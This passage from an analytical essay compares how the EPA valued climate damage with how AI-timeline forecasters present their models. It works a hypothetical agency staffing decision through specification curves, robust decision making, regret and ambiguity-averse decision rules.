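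Prest also objected to how the department had used a study he co-wrote, which tested 800 equations relating temperature to output. The department quoted a range from an 86 percent loss to a 388 percent gain and concluded that the net effect was "likely positive". That range came from equations in which heat affects growth, which the study advised against relying on. The study also reported a range for equations in which heat affects the level of output, from an 8.5 percent loss to a 1.8 percent gain, with a 92 percent chance of a loss. A wide range is easy to quote as the whole result if it isn't labeled with the type of equation that produced it.

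Other economists told the department that its findings were "woefully out of date", according to the Salata Institute's *Environmental economists respond to Trump administration climate report* (2025). On the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon* reported that DSCIM gives much lower and possibly negative values under assumptions Heritage considers more reasonable, and concluded that the model was not robust enough to guide regulation. Sensitivity to assumptions is a good reason to publish several results, but it isn't a reason to choose zero over $230.

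The EPA came close to valuing climate damage at zero when it proposed to repeal its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Chemnick's *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* (2025) describes the draft analysis, in which the agency claimed savings of up to $444 billion a year and gave no value for climate damage. The agency still said that any reliable value would be "orders of magnitude less than the benefits of the proposed action", which implies about $4 billion a year at most. Under President Biden, the EPA had estimated the climate benefits of its rules for light and medium vehicles at $150 billion a year. So the agency declined to estimate the damage but relied on an upper limit for it. In the same draft, it assumed gasoline would cost $1 a gallon less than earlier projections, without data showing how it reached that figure. It therefore treated uncertainty as a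 reason to leave out climate damage, but not as a reason to leave out its gasoline price assumption.

The final repeal, in February 2026, rested on a lack of statutory authority (EPA 2026). By then the agency had dropped the draft's attacks on climate science, as E&E News reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. Criticism of the models was therefore the argument for removing the dollar value but not the legal basis for the repeal. It probably did not cause the change of policy either, since the president's order also complained about energy costs, slow permits and American competitiveness. The EPA has also applied the argument to other pollutants. In January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone, on the grounds that its past practice had given the public "false precision", according to Harvard EELP's *EPA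 Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the EPA found net benefits both for adopting the standards in 2024 and, in three of four scenarios, for repealing them in 2026. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), a Resources for the Future analysis, estimates that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost consumers $170 billion up to 2050 and give manufacturers $864 billion. Including $1.4 trillion in climate damage produces a net loss of about $710 billion. Repeal would have a net benefit if the damage were less than half that figure. The EPA's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon is more than three times the interagency group's, so experts who prefer different estimates could reasonably disagree about whether repeal has a net benefit. Publishing the break-even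 point would have been more informative than publishing either total.

### What AI forecasters publish

No agency sets rules for AI forecasts, but the AI Futures Project has developed practices that others could copy. Its model is on a public website where visitors can change the inputs and, since August 2026, choose among the three anchors. Lifland and colleagues also offer an app for the simple three-number version. They publish each forecaster's "all-things-considered" dates alongside the model's output, so readers can see how much the forecasters adjusted the model's results by judgement. They date every revision and include a record of how their forecasts have changed since 2021.

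They also announce changes to the equations. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm helps only once the company has trained a model with it. This change lowered the forecast probability of a very fast takeoff. A reader who saw only the new probability might have attributed the drop to new evidence about AI.

The forecasts are explicitly conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, but that is the assumption a government would most like to vary. Sarma and colleagues recommend other conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

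The main gap is that the August summary chart shows a curve for each forecaster but not for each shape of the time-horizon trend, even though changing the growth factor d can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by two decades. Visitors to the website can change d themselves, but few people who read a headline date will.

### A filled-in example

Scientists in other fields have developed ways to display such choices. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes one. The researcher lists every defensible way of analysing the data, runs them all, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A panel underneath marks which choices produced each result. The paper's best-known example re-examines a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Of 1,728 defensible analyses, only a small fraction gave a statistically significant effect. A reader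 can see from the plot whether one choice, such as dropping the deadliest storms, drives the high estimates.

The method shows the range of results and what drives it. It doesn't produce probabilities, for the same reason that weighting Epoch AI's eight curves equally doesn't produce them.

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli et al., 2020) asks modellers to vary all their assumptions together and to admit what they don't know. It also warns that detail can hide a weak point. Its example is a safety assessment for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which combined 286 smaller models to make projections a million years ahead. One key quantity, the time water needs to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. An AI model with dozens of parameters has a similar weak point if one of them sets the shape of the trend.

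Suppose a government agency is considering a standby team for the arrival of AI with a one-year time horizon (2,000 hours). The team costs $10 million for three years and would prevent $40 million of harm if the AI arrived in that time. Hiring the team lowers expected cost if the chance of arrival within three years is above 25 percent. The horizon is 1 hour today, and the first doubling takes between 3 and 5 months, with every value equally likely. The forecast could look like this.

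| | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Equal doublings | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central arrival time | 27 months | 44 months | 74 months |
| Range from the first doubling time | 21 to 34 months | 33 to 55 months | 55 to 92 months |
| Chance of arrival within three years | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Weight | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Reason for the weight | Recent doublings were quicker, and very long tasks may need few new skills | The simplest curve that fits the long-run trend | Growth in chips and staff may slow |
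| Expected length of the doubling from 64 to 128 hours, relative to the first | 0.53 | 1 | 1.77 |
| Observation that would reject the form | That doubling takes as long as the first | It takes under three-quarters or over four-thirds as long | It takes no longer than the first |

The combined chance of arrival within three years is 46 percent, and the median is 38 months. Differences between the three forms account for 85 percent of the variance in the arrival date, so measuring the current doubling time more precisely would narrow the forecast very little.

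The agency's decision is less sensitive to the weights than the median arrival date is. If w is the weight on shrinking doublings, and the weights on the other two forms keep their present ratio, the chance of arrival within three years is w + 0.106(1 − w), which reaches 25 percent when w is 16 percent. Someone who gives that form 20 percent and someone who gives it 60 percent would disagree about the median by about a year, but both should hire the team because both weights are above 16 percent.

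The last row of the table is harder to use. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is shorter, the doubling from 64 to 128 hours ends after 21 months, only about six months before the milestone. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so at present nobody could make this observation. A forecaster should report that limit too, because plans must still allow for a form that nobody can reject in time.

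### Whether to publish a flawed model

titotal objected to people making life decisions on the April 2025 timelines model. A physicist expects a model to have a strong conceptual basis or to have passed tests against data before anyone acts on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal also declined to offer a replacement, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence". The advice was to look for plans that survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast does.

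*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives. Lifland's example is whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols without considering AI has assumed that it is far off, while someone who avoids long commitments because the future is uncertain has assumed that it may be near. Lifland would rather make the guess explicit, and thinks "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The response adds that a published model shows the forecasters' reasoning, lets critics correct it, and makes intermediate predictions that people can check before the milestone arrives.

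Those last benefits are real, since titotal and Peter Johnson did find errors and the forecasters have graded their predictions for 2025. The forecasters also note that military planners learn from simulating an invasion of Taiwan even though nobody can predict how a war would go. This is a good defence of the *AI 2027* scenario, but a weaker one of a timelines model, which is meant to produce a date, because planners don't use war games to predict when an invasion will happen.

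The record suggests that such a model can support decisions that would stay the same after its estimates are corrected. Someone who turned down law school because the median was August 2027 would have seen it move to November 2029 after corrections. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues' individual medians for the easier Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The corrections also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. Someone who would change plans at a 10 percent chance should have done so both before and after the corrections, while someone with a 50 percent threshold was relying on the part of the model most likely to change.

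Pindyck accepted that a flawed model might be better than none if modellers were frank about its flaws. Planning without a model also has a drawback, which is harder to see. The EPA's draft gave climate damage no value and so counted it as zero, and an organisation that leaves AI out of a ten-year plan has in effect forecast that little will change. For some choices, a compromise could do badly whichever forecast is right. An official who expects powerful AI in three years would work with whoever is in office now, while one who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise.

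The forecasters agree with titotal that plans should be robust, but find the advice hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty might mean spreading the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years, which puts 0.3 percent on the next three, or it might mean giving some weight to the short timelines of AI company executives, which puts far more on those three years. Decision theorists have worked on rules that don't require a single agreed probability distribution.

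### Deciding without one distribution

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing how likely each one is. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. A common measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

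In the standby team example, the agency could also hire a core group for $3 million now and pay $9 million more to expand it if the horizon passes 64 hours within 20 months. With the first doubling fixed at 4 months, the horizon passes 64 hours after about 19 months if doubling times shrink, and after 24 months or more under the other two forms.

| Plan | Cost if doublings shrink | Cost otherwise | Largest regret |
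|---|---|---|---|
| Full team now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| No team | $40 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| Core group, expanded on the signal | $12 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The staged plan has by far the smallest regret, and the agency can see this without choosing weights. But if nobody notices the signal, it costs $43 million when doublings shrink, which is worse than having no team. On this measure, the staged plan beats hiring the full team only if the chance of missing the signal is below about 26 percent.

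Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers of this kind, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A project of two working weeks is 80 hours, five times the limit of METR's current tasks, so anyone who adopts the first trigger would also have to fund a way to observe it. Sarma and colleagues also ask for independent, continuing evaluation and for monitoring that is faster than yearly assessments.

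Economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for people who have a preferred model and suspect it is wrong. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who may distort the model's probabilities to make the plan look as bad as possible, but pays a penalty that grows with the distortion. If a plan costs cᵢ with probability pᵢ, the rule treats its cost as

θ ln(p₁e^(c₁/θ) + p₂e^(c₂/θ) + …)

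where θ sets the size of the penalty. A very large θ gives the ordinary expected cost, and a θ near zero gives the worst case. Take θ as $20 million. With a 46 percent chance of arrival, having no team has an expected cost of $18.5 million but counts as $27.5 million under the rule. The full team costs $10 million whatever happens, so its cost doesn't change, and the agency should hire it at any chance above 10 percent instead of 25.

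Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ so that the opponent uses only distortions that would be hard to detect in the available data. Early data distinguish the time-horizon curves poorly, so this rule allows large distortions. But it only multiplies the probabilities already in the model, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. An agency certain that doubling times would lengthen would assign zero probability to arrival within three years, and this kind of caution would not raise it.

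In *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics* (2020), Loïc Berger and Massimo Marinacci distinguish risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is right, and the possibility that every model is wrong. Someone who is averse to ambiguity dislikes disagreement between models more than an equal amount of risk within one. Without the standby team, expected harm is $40 million if doublings shrink, $5.7 million if they are equal and nothing if they lengthen. An ambiguity-averse agency could square each of those figures before averaging them, which penalises a plan that does very badly under one form. It would then hire the team once shrinking doublings had a weight of 5 percent, compared with 16 percent for an agency that averages the unsquared figures. How strongly to penalise disagreement is a value judgement that data cannot settle.

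Weitzman had a simpler argument for tight limits on greenhouse gases, which he saw as insurance against a small chance of an extreme outcome. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average, because a fire would ruin them. Similarly, if the chance of arrival within three years were 20 percent, the agency's expected loss would be $8 million, less than the cost of the team, but paying for the team might still be sensible.

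Insurance is worth buying only if it pays out, which was Nordhaus's point about an asteroid that nothing could deflect. Its price also matters. If the AI arrives late, the agency has lost $10 million on the standby team. Halting a line of AI research for a decade would also forgo whatever that research would have produced, so the weight on an early arrival would have to be much higher to justify a halt. The 16 percent figure therefore applies only to the standby team, and a forecaster advising on a halt would have to work out a separate one.
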